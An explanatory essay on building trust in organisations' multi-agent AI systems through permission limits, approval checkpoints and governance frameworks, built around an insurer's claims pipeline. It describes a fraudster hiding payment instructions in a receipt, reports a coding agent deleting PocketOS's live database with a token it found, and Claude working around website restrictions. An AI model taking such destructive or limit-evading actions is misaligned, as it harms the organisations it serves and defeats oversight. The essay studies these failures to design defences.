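# Building trust in organisations' multi-agent AI systems through limits and governance

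## What it means for an organisation to trust a group of AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or a web browser, observes the result and repeats. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops, an agent can try something, see it fail and try something else. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Companies and public bodies have begun to use such systems to write software, process documents and answer customers. The deploying organisation, meaning the company or public body that runs the agents, is accountable for what they do. It must decide how far to rely on work that nobody has fully checked, as managers already do with employees and suppliers.

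Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts any channel of influence as a link, including a file that two agents both read and edit. Two office assistants that share a calendar can therefore form a multi-agent system, even if nobody meant to build one. The agents can also have the same design. An organisation can start many copies from one specification, each working from its own context, the text that the model takes as input.

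Organisations split work among agents for much the same reasons they split it among people. Commercial coding agents start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, a router agent reads a query and sends it to a specialist. Splitting the work also lets an organisation give each agent only the permissions its part needs, and prevent the agent that requests a payment from also approving it. The practice was still new when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups for their account of mid-2026. They found that organisations seldom deliberately connected agents outside coding, and that tightly scoped customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time.

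### An insurer's claims pipeline

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes Project Nemo, a live system that handles Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts. It uses seven agents, including a planner agent that starts the workflow, a coverage agent that checks the policy, a weather agent that confirms there was a storm, and a cyber agent that monitors data security. According to the trade publication Insurance News, a human makes the final payout decision. In 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reported that claims under 500 Australian dollars took less than a day, down from about seven days. Customers benefit greatly from the faster processing, but speed alone does not show that the decisions were right.

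A simpler insurer might use three agents. The triage agent reads each claim form and its attachments, extracts the facts and sorts the claim. The assessment agent compares those facts with the policy and works out what the insurer owes. The payment agent sends the money. In a handoff, one agent passes work or information to the next. An agent delegates when it passes on a task together with some authority to act. The insurer is the principal, the party on whose authority the agents act.

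The payment agent is connected to the insurer's bank, so its capability, meaning what it is technically able to do, includes sending any sum in the account. Its autonomy is how far the insurer lets it decide and act without a person's involvement, and this can be much narrower. For example, the insurer might let the agent pay claims of up to 500 dollars alone but require it to stop at an approval checkpoint and wait for permission to pay anything larger. The agent's boundary is the set of tools, data, actions and spending that the insurer allows it. A constraint is a rule that keeps the agent inside that boundary. It can be an instruction to the model or separate software that blocks actions outside the boundary.

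### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust, in this setting, is the insurer's willingness to rely on the agents without checking everything they do. The idea comes from research on people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. She risks little, so Mayer and colleagues do not count her cooperation as trust. Predictability is not enough either. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but this does not make them willing to bring it.

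Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trusted party that would justify relying on it. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list from earlier research to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a good analyst may be a poor choice for calling an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that person finds acceptable. Ability applies fairly easily to software. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because the 1995 definition assumes a party that appears to act with a will of its own, and it is unclear what goodwill would mean in a payment agent.

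In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See matched ability, integrity and benevolence in people with performance, process and purpose in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. An assessment agent that has made ten thousand correct decisions on spoiled food has a strong performance record. If the insurer then uses it for flood damage, that record covers a different task, and the designers may never have intended the use. Lee and See also report, from research on trust between people, that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single basis.

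Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour that other pressures also affect. A claims handler who doubts the assessment agent may still accept its answers because she is two hundred files behind. This makes it hard to infer trust from how often staff accept an agent's output.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. Lee and See describe how people misuse automation when they trust it too much and leave it unused when they trust it too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. An insurer therefore gains nothing by raising its staff's trust in the agents without regard to the agents' reliability.

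Calibration also depends on how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. An insurer that trusts its pipeline as a whole may not notice that triage has worsened while assessment has held steady.

### Early work on trust between programs

Long before language models, computer scientists asked whether one program could decide to trust another. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) described trust with simple mathematics that a programmer could build into an artificial agent. The agent estimated how much it trusted another agent in a particular situation and cooperated if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Marsh tried the scheme on a testbed of simple trusting agents. He offered it as a tool for discussing trust precisely and expected others to revise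 it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, described trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, the state of mind of an agent that prefers to have another do the task. Their earlier *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998; the initials stand for multi-agent systems) had presented trust as a bet that carries risk. To make the bet, an agent must believe that the other is competent, that it will in fact do the task, and that relying on it is necessary or at least better than not relying on it. The 2000 paper turns the strength of such beliefs into a number between 0 and 1:

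degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the other will act

Suppose a claims manager is 95 per cent sure the payment agent will have the data and bank connection it needs, 90 per cent sure it can do the job and 90 per cent sure it will finish the job. Multiplying these gives about 77 per cent, which is lower than any of the three. The multiplication assumes that the beliefs are independent. That is doubtful for agents built on language models, because the same weakness in a model could make an agent both less able to do the task and more likely to stray from it.

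The formula also helps separate problems with an agent from problems with its surroundings, a use Castelfranchi and Falcone cared about more. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commercial risk. They agreed that this would be true if trust were only a probability. But two managers can arrive at the same 0.77 for different reasons, which need different remedies. The insurer should repair the bank connection if that keeps failing, or improve the agent if it misreads policies.

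Castelfranchi and Falcone also disagree with Mayer and colleagues about whether safeguards can replace trust. Suppose that software outside the model blocks every payment above 500 dollars that an insurer's agents try to make. On the 1995 definition, the insurer now has little need for trust, because the block has removed most of its vulnerability. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that safe surroundings reduce the trust that the agent itself must earn, but they treat confidence in those surroundings as part of trust, not a substitute for it. Their account seems to fit this case better, because the insurer still relies on the software that enforces the cap and on the employee who set it.

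They say checking should stop when the next piece of evidence about the other party would cost more to collect than it would add to the decision.

### Who relies on whom

The discussion so far concerns one party trusting another, but a pipeline involves more than two parties. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three relationships in software development. In developer–agent trust, a programmer relies on an agent's work and can inspect or reject it. In agent–agent trust, one agent relies on what another has produced. In organisation–system trust, a team or company relies on the results as a whole, which raises questions of accountability and long-term risk. Similarly, at the insurer, a claims handler uses the assessment agent, the assessment agent works from the triage agent's summary, and the board lets the pipeline settle claims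 in the company's name.

The paper's title recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 observation that anyone who runs a program also relies, usually without thinking about it, on the chain of tools that produced it. V and colleagues find the same pattern in a chain of coding agents. In their example, a developer approves an architecture that one agent has drawn up, and a second agent writes code from it. The developer never reads the architecture again but still relies on it through the code. Reliance also depends on whether the developer reviews the work, even when the work is the same. A developer who reads a small software fix before accepting it can catch a mistake. If an agent adds the identical fix without review, a subtle error may stay hidden until the software fails in use, so the developer should demand stronger evidence beforehand. The framework is conceptual, and V and colleagues make no empirical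 claim for it. It still helps in asking whose trust is at issue, since a handler's confidence in one agent is poor evidence for the board.

Trust between agents differs from the other kinds. The agents in Marsh's testbed calculated whether to cooperate, but a language model mostly takes what it receives at face value, and Reid and colleagues observe that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. So when the assessment agent "trusts" the triage agent, it is usually following a default that the insurer built in, perhaps without noticing, rather than making a judgement.

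### Three governance tiers

How much the insurer can do about such defaults depends on who controls the linked agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into governance tiers according to the least common governance that binds the interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them. Trust rests on provenance, meaning the insurer knows where each agent came from because it deployed them all. The three-agent pipeline belongs in this tier even if an outside vendor supplies the model, since Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the insurer as joint deployers of one agent. Provenance is a limited basis for trust, because the insurer can know who can fix the triage agent without knowing whether it reads dates correctly.

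In federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. If the insurer's assessment agent collects quotes from repair firms' agents on a common platform, the insurer cannot inspect or reconfigure those agents, so its trust in them depends on the platform's rules and shared infrastructure.

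In open environments, no central authority binds the parties. An organisation therefore distrusts other parties by default, limits what each interaction can affect, and trusts only what it can verify. Participants may voluntarily adopt common standards, which raises the baseline of trust somewhat. Risks accumulate from one tier to the next, so an insurer in the open tier still faces all the risks of its internal pipeline.

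Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation's decisions about deployment, rather than technical capability, determine which tier it enters. Their own warning about customers complicates this, because a policyholder may ask a personal agent to fill in the claim form, which brings an agent that the insurer does not govern into the system. The insurer decided only to accept claims online, and may still believe that it runs a closed pipeline when it has the risks of an open one.

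### Where the pipeline can fail

Suppose a storm cuts power across a city and thousands of households claim for spoiled food. One customer writes that the power failed on the 3rd and she threw the food away on the 5th. The triage agent records the 5th as the date of the incident.

The way one agent hands a task to another affects what the second agent does. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office chatbot that passes on a travel request in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure city. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They recommend structured handoffs, which for an insurance claim would mean fixed fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. The process then stops if a field is empty, but it continues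 if the date entered is wrong.

The assessment agent looks up the weather for the 5th, finds clear skies and recommends rejection, reasoning soundly from a false input. Reid and colleagues class this as a cascading failure. They cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An assessment agent that runs on the same model as the triage agent may miss the same errors. If it handles several customers in one context, it may also include one customer's details in another's letter by mistake.

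The payment step is vulnerable because the triage agent, which has no permission to pay anyone, can send messages to an agent that has it. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an attached receipt and the triage agent passes it along, the payment agent may treat the request as legitimate and send the money. Security engineers call an agent that is tricked into misusing its authority in this way a confused deputy. The insurer can guard against this by checking, at the moment of payment, that the principal has authorised that specific payment, regardless of what the triage agent wrote.

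After a storm, the person at an approval checkpoint faces hundreds of requests. Repeated approvals wear down their attention until review becomes automatic, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. If a payment later proves wrong, the evidence may be spread across the records of three agents, each of which acted reasonably on the information it had.

People who build and govern these systems disagree about how to establish trust in them. Some would fix in advance what each agent can access and spend, so that a bad decision by the model can do only limited harm. Some rely on accountable people, who approve the serious actions and answer for the results. Others would increase an agent's autonomy in steps as evidence of its good work builds up. Others rely on shared roles and rules, giving every agent an identity and norms that its counterparts can expect it to follow. Critics doubt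 that anyone should engineer trust in such systems at all, because a system that people trust may not deserve it.

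## Fixing in advance what agents can do

An insurer can check the software that stands between its payment agent and the bank, even though it cannot work out from examining the language model what the model will do with the next claim. If that software blocks every transfer above 500 dollars, a transfer of 5,000 dollars fails whether the model misread a form, followed a fraudster's hidden instruction or reasoned badly. The strongest argument for fixing limits in advance is that a limit enforced outside the model holds whatever the model outputs, so the insurer need not trust the model's judgement on anything the limit covers.

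Engineers can also test a few lines of ordinary code far more thoroughly than a model that accepts any text. The cap keeps working when the insurer replaces the model, and three agents that agree on a mistake cannot override it. Reid and colleagues point out that companies already limit employees' permissions in much the same way. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, suggests that trust might then depend less on the language model alone than on the architecture of the system around it.

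### Restricting tools, data and messages

The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold a tool. A triage agent with no connection to the bank cannot itself pay anyone, however persuasive the text it reads. Limiting data is harder, because an agent needs some data to do its job and may repeat it in the wrong place. Telling the agent to protect private information is not enough. In tests by Mireshghallah and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, agents summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40 per cent, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts.

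An insurer can instead start each claim with an empty context, so there are no other customers' details to leak. It can also keep real details away from the model altogether by having the assessment agent draft letters with placeholders for the name, address and account number. A separate program checks that the agent may output each value and then fills it in. In another design that Reid and colleagues describe, a planning agent writes a short script but never processes the data itself. An interpreter runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and stops it from reaching any unauthorised destination.

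Messages between agents need limits too. The fixed fields of a structured handoff reveal missing information and also restrict what one agent can pass to another. If the triage agent can fill in only those fields, it can't pass on a sentence asking for a transfer to a new account. Software can also check each field before the next agent receives it, for example by rejecting a date in the future or an amount above the policy's cover. Adding a free-text field would bring back some of the danger. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments an organisation can make. They cite a study that attributed about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

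### Authority that narrows at each delegation

An agent that starts another agent, called a sub-agent, could simply pass on everything it is able to do. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each step, so that the sub-agent receives only permissions specific to its task. Sets make the rule precise. If each agent's permissions form a set of allowed actions, such as "read claim 4711", then:

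sub-agent's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ task's needs ∩ company policy

The symbol ∩ means only the actions that appear in all three sets, and ⊆ means that the sub-agent receives no actions beyond those. Since every agent's set lies inside its parent's, authority cannot grow along a chain of delegation, however long it is.

Suppose the insurer adds a coordinator agent that opens each claim and starts a triage agent, an assessment agent and a payment agent to handle it. Company policy lets agents pay up to 500 dollars per claim. One customer claims 180 dollars for spoiled food.

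| Permission, for this claim only | Coordinator | Triage | Assessment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the form and attachments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the policy and weather records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recommend a decision | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pay the account on file | Up to $500 | No | No | Up to $180 |
| Change the customer's bank details | No | No | No | No |

The payment agent may send only 180 dollars, although policy would allow 500, because its task needs no more. No agent can change the customer's bank details, because the coordinator lacks that permission under the policy and can only pass on permissions it has. The payment agent gets its authority from the coordinator, and messages from the triage agent only give it information.

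Under the restrictions in the table, the assessment agent cannot read the original form. This protects it from instructions hidden in an attachment but also prevents it from noticing that the triage agent recorded the wrong date. The coordinator is also a weak point because it must hold every permission it hands out. The insurer could reduce this risk by making the coordinator an ordinary program, with no language model for a fraudster to mislead.

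A set of permissions also does not keep a running total. If a parent agent may spend 500 dollars and gives the same permission to ten sub-agents, each stays within its parent's set, but together they can spend 5,000 dollars. A spending limit therefore needs a single shared balance, from which the software deducts every payment.

### Checking again at the moment of action

Narrow permissions do not stop someone from tricking an agent into misusing authority it legitimately has, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The payment agent's job is to send money, so a malicious request to send money does not stand out. Reid and colleagues would therefore check authorisation at every privileged action instead of once at the start of the task.

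At the insurer, an ordinary program called a payment gateway could do this. When the payment agent asks to send 180 dollars, the gateway looks up the claim in a record that the triage agent cannot edit. It contacts the bank only if the record shows that the insurer has approved this amount for this account and has not already paid it. The gateway must also identify which agent is asking, so each agent needs its own identity.

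Reid and colleagues argue that authorisation needs another check at handoffs, delays, retries and changes of context. If the bank's confirmation gets lost and the payment agent tries again, the gateway finds the earlier payment and does not make a second one. If the customer withdraws her claim at noon, the nine o'clock approval no longer counts. In a long chain of delegation, withdrawing permission must also interrupt agents already at work.

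An agent that lacks a permission might also configure and launch a sub-agent to take the forbidden action for it. The delegation rule prevents this, as long as software outside the agents applies it whenever a new agent starts.

### Stopping agents and capping what they use

If an operator stops the coordinator but its sub-agents keep running, they become orphans, working unsupervised and perhaps without anyone's knowledge. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which a coordinating agent that shuts down also signals its sub-agents to stop. Those sub-agents must pass the signal on to any others they have started. A coordinator that crashes may not send the signal, so each sub-agent also needs a time limit after which it shuts down automatically. Operators can limit the effects of any that still keep running by capping the number of sub-agents, their requests to other software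 and the resources they use.

For example, the insurer might let each payment agent run for ten minutes, allow 50 agents at once and cap total automatic payments at 20,000 dollars a day. If every other safeguard failed after a storm, the agents could wrongly pay out at most 20,000 dollars a day. The board does not need to judge how the model reasons to decide whether the company could bear that loss. However, the cap would also delay payments to honest customers on busy days.

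### Bounded and adaptive systems

The claims pipeline is what Alglave calls a bounded agentic system. Its agents may plan, delegate and act, but its designers fix in advance what the system can see, which tools it can use, what effects it can have and when it must stop. They also fix the agents' roles, so an agent that carries out tasks cannot call new tools, start coordinating others or open a workflow outside the bounds.

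A governable adaptive system may go beyond fixed bounds, but it must stay within explicit governance rules that describe its legitimate behaviour. An agent that carries out tasks may begin to coordinate other agents if it receives that authority explicitly, but its permissions may not widen silently as its role changes.

Suppose a claim includes a damaged freezer, which the insurer's designers did not anticipate. In a bounded system, the assessment agent would stop and send the claim to a person. In an adaptive one, it might start a new agent to collect repair quotes, under a rule that any agent may request quotes but none may disclose a customer's payment history. Designers of the adaptive system don't have to list every tool and workflow, but they must state what has to remain true even in workflows they did not foresee, and state it precisely enough for software to check. This is much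 harder than comparing a tool's name with a list.

Alglave considers even bounded systems hard to control with current technology, because language models do not always follow their instructions and do not clearly separate them from the content they process. Alglave suggests more rigorous ways to write prompts, including a restricted form of English, but concludes that agentic systems will probably also need enforceable controls in their architecture.

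### Attaching constraints to each skill

A large company has hundreds of procedures, and somebody has to write limits for all of them. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a proposal from Yahoo, would attach the limits to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. Each skill would list the resources it may touch, the role the agent needs and the steps that require a person's approval. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files, of which only 14.5 per cent specified security or governance constraints.

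The skills can also contain validators, short programs that return pass or fail. One of Bakal's examples is a skill for releasing a new version of an online service. Before the release, validators check that the company permits changes at that hour and that the new version has passed its tests. During the release, another checks that the effects stay within one service. Afterwards, others check that the service is working properly and that engineers can restore the old version. The agent is given the constraints before it makes a plan, so it can make one that satisfies them. The software that runs the agent rejects any tool call outside the skill's declared scope.

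Bakal's boldest claim is that when an agent chains several skills together, the workflow's governance is "safe by construction" because it inherits all the skills' validators. Adding a skill does add checks and removes none, but this does not make the combination safe.

Suppose the insurer relaxes its policy and adds a skill for updating bank details, with validators that check whether the new account exists and the customer is currently insured. Another skill pays claims, and its validators check the approval, the amount and whether the account matches the one on file. A fraudster who gets an agent to change the bank details and then pay a claim passes every check and receives the money. A waiting period after any change of bank details would prevent this, but neither skill's author had a reason to write that rule, because it concerns the two skills in combination.

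Bakal compares the scheme to type safety in programming, where well-typed components combine into well-typed programs. Type safety depends on strict rules for combining components, and computer scientists have proved that these rules are sufficient for particular languages. Validators can be any script a team writes, and Bakal offers no comparable proof for them.

Bakal reports that not all of the 87 skills Yahoo deployed had validators, described as checks that an agent runs before it declares a task complete. If the model decides whether to run these checks, the insurer or any other user must still trust the model. Bakal also concedes that skills from different teams can refer to one another in loops, give conflicting next steps or point to skills that no longer exist. A survey of 67 Yahoo engineers found that the skills saved each engineer an average of 2.6 hours a week, which suggests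 they are useful but does not show whether they combine safely.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

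Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that when Crane confronted the agent, it quoted a written rule it had already been given. The rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had sent its deletion request directly to Railway. Any engineer would have understood the rule's purpose, but taken literally it may not have covered the deletion, so the database's safety depended on how a model interpreted it.

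In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a digital key, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. Abdelwahab admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required. The task needed only the staging environment, so a token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion.

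A delay would have greatly reduced the damage. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. PocketOS had about 30 hours of disruption before Railway recovered the data. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), some critics said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, and Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". His reply does not justify the set-up, because an agent's boundary depends on everything it can reach, including keys that nobody meant to give it. The PocketOS incident involved a single agent, but in a multi-agent system one agent could find such a key and pass it to the others.

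Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, seems to have drawn the same lesson after a Claude Code agent deleted his company's production database. None of his preventive measures changed the agent itself. Chandler reports that Grigorev added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Companies that build the models face the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in others it worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During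 Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting access is the kind of limit this view recommends, because it works however the model interprets its instructions. But some of the restrictions that Claude worked around were also outside the model. They blocked one route to a result and left another open. An external limit works regardless of what the model decides only if it covers every route to the action. An insurer can come close to this with its bank connection, because all the money passes through one gateway, but covering every route is much harder on the open web.

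### Harm within the limits, and work outside them

Agents can cause harm even when their limits have no gaps. The assessment agent could reject a thousand honest claims without spending any money or opening a forbidden file. The insurer could add a rule that stops the pipeline when the rejection rate doubles, but the rate might rise slowly, or the agent might reject the wrong customers at the usual rate. Limits are good for bounding losses that someone can foresee and measure, such as money paid out, but they do much less to ensure that agents do their permitted work well.

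Tight limits also exclude much of the work organisations want agents to do. In a conventional risk assessment, assessors list a system's activities before anyone approves it. Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, and that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent's actions until the conventional assessment works. A narrowed agent can still be valuable where a company makes many similar decisions, as with spoiled food, but this approach favours procedural tasks. An agent that investigates why complaints have risen must choose its questions and sources as it goes, and a manager could not list them all in advance without doing much of the investigation first.

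Defenders of limits can reply that many tasks do not need so much freedom. Reid and colleagues themselves advise organisations to consider whether a fixed workflow would be enough before deploying an autonomous agent. This advice is sensible, but fixed workflows cannot do the open-ended work.

A better reply, which Reid and colleagues also raise as a possibility, is to assess each plan rather than everything the agent might ever do. The agent investigating complaints would propose which records to read and whom to contact, and the company would grant permissions for that job alone. The company can then use the delegation rule again, because it can see from the plan what the task needs. If the plan changes during the job, the agent must request permission again. Someone must still judge whether the plan is acceptable, just as someone must choose the right token, and Singapore's 2026 framework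 for agents accordingly calls for accountable people as well as technical limits.

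## Making people approve and answer for what agents do

An insurer cannot sue or discipline its payment agent, or make it repay a customer. If its agents wrongly reject a thousand claims, the customers need someone to explain the decisions, correct them and bear the cost, which only people and organisations can do. Jasmin Lau, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, told parliament in November 2026, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports her view that confidence in an agent depends on knowing which agent it is, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

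Where the harm from an agent's action would be serious and hard to undo, the person who will answer for it should decide beforehand whether the agent may act. An insurer can apologise for a late payment and add interest, but it cannot take back a customer's medical details once an agent has emailed them to a stranger. The case for approval depends on the claim that people can fairly answer only for decisions they had a real chance to prevent. Accountability alone does not require prior approval, since a car maker answers for faulty brakes although no director inspects each car.

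A person can also notice what a fixed limit misses. Suppose a customer claims for insulin that spoiled in a power cut. The assessment agent rejects the claim because the policy covers only food, and no cap or permission prevents this. A claims manager would realise that the customer may have no medicine and ring her that day, whatever the policy covers.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has built its guidance on agents around human accountability. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched the guidance at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that wrote it, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, has four dimensions:

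- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** An organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibilities among its teams and suppliers, and chooses the points where a person must approve.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It tests agents separately and together, releases them gradually and monitors them afterwards.
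- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions, and trains employees so that they keep the skills to do the work themselves.

IMDA expects organisations to go back and forth between these. If monitoring turns up something odd, the organisation should reassess the risk and perhaps tighten the limits.

Much of the advice on accountability is about who does what: senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. IMDA's example is PwC Singapore, where three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper oversight. PwC's technology risk team advises on controls, its AI Factory builds and maintains the system, and subject specialists check each draft before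 anyone relies on it. An insurer could divide responsibility for its claims pipeline in the same way, with the claims director as use case owner. It would also need contracts that set out the model vendor's obligations, because customers will complain to the insurer.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. In May, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and named no trigger. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the government released a starter kit in October for testing agents' safety and reliability. That month,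 CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

### Where to place approval checkpoints

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a checkpoint, for instance when an agent opens a database outside its normal work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

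Read literally, this would require a person to approve every 180-dollar payment for spoiled food. MDDI was stricter still in its reply to Lim, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Yet IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The insurer must therefore choose its own threshold. If it reviews only payments above 500 dollars, a thousand wrong payments of 180 dollars would cost it 180,000 dollars without reaching a reviewer, so it also needs a checkpoint on the running total.

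A checkpoint on payments also never catches a wrongly rejected claim, because no money is sent. The insurer would need a second checkpoint before any rejection letter goes out. The recruitment software company X0PA, another of IMDA's examples, has people approve both the shortlist and the final choice of candidate. A manager who saw only the finalists would not know whom the agents had screened out.

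In a chain of agents, an early check can catch an error before later agents build on it. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to read tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. People check the work after the agents assess the financial documents, and again before the bank relies on the memo. The insurer's reviewer could likewise compare the incident date with the customer's form before the assessment agent looks up the weather. If the reviewer checked only at the end of the pipeline, they would see just a well-argued rejection based on the wrong day's weather.

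IMDA wants each approval request to be short and to make the risk clear. A yes or no is enough for access to a database. For a complicated plan, it may be better to let the reviewer edit it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification, which makes absent-minded approval harder. If no reviewer is available, or an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the action should not go ahead.

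The checkpoint should be software outside the model, like a spending cap. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval. The insurer's payment gateway should therefore take each approval directly from the reviewer.

### Why reviewers stop looking

The main objection to approval checkpoints is that a person can approve an action without considering it. One reason is automation bias, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine that has built up a good record. It can affect even a reviewer with only five files a day. If the last two hundred recommendations were right, she expects the next one to be right too, and this expectation grows stronger the better the agent is.

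Repetition causes fatigue, which can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the agent. Volume is a separate problem, because even a diligent reviewer has limited time. According to a commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch, an employee may properly review 10 decisions a day but clearly cannot review 10,000, although the organisation can say in both cases that a human supervises the system. A claims handler who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks.

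Adding agents makes this worse. An insurer can start fifty more in a minute, each able to send requests, but the number of reviewers stays the same. This leads to the oversight saturation that Reid and colleagues warn of.

A checkpoint where the reviewer has too many approvals to check properly may be worse than none if others take less care because of it. The developer of the payment agent may test it less thoroughly because a person checks every payment, while that person assumes that the developer tested it. After an error, the company may blame the employee who approved the payment, though she had only 72 seconds to find the mistake. This undermines the argument for approval, since she had no real chance to prevent the error.

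### How auto mode replaces routine approvals

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and that some avoided them by switching off permission checks. Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

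Actions that could do little damage skip the classifier. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can review Claude's changes later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and the launch of sub-agents. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, which clears most of the false alarms.

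Anthropic restricts what the classifier can read. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive web pages or file contents, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent if any of it looks like an attack.

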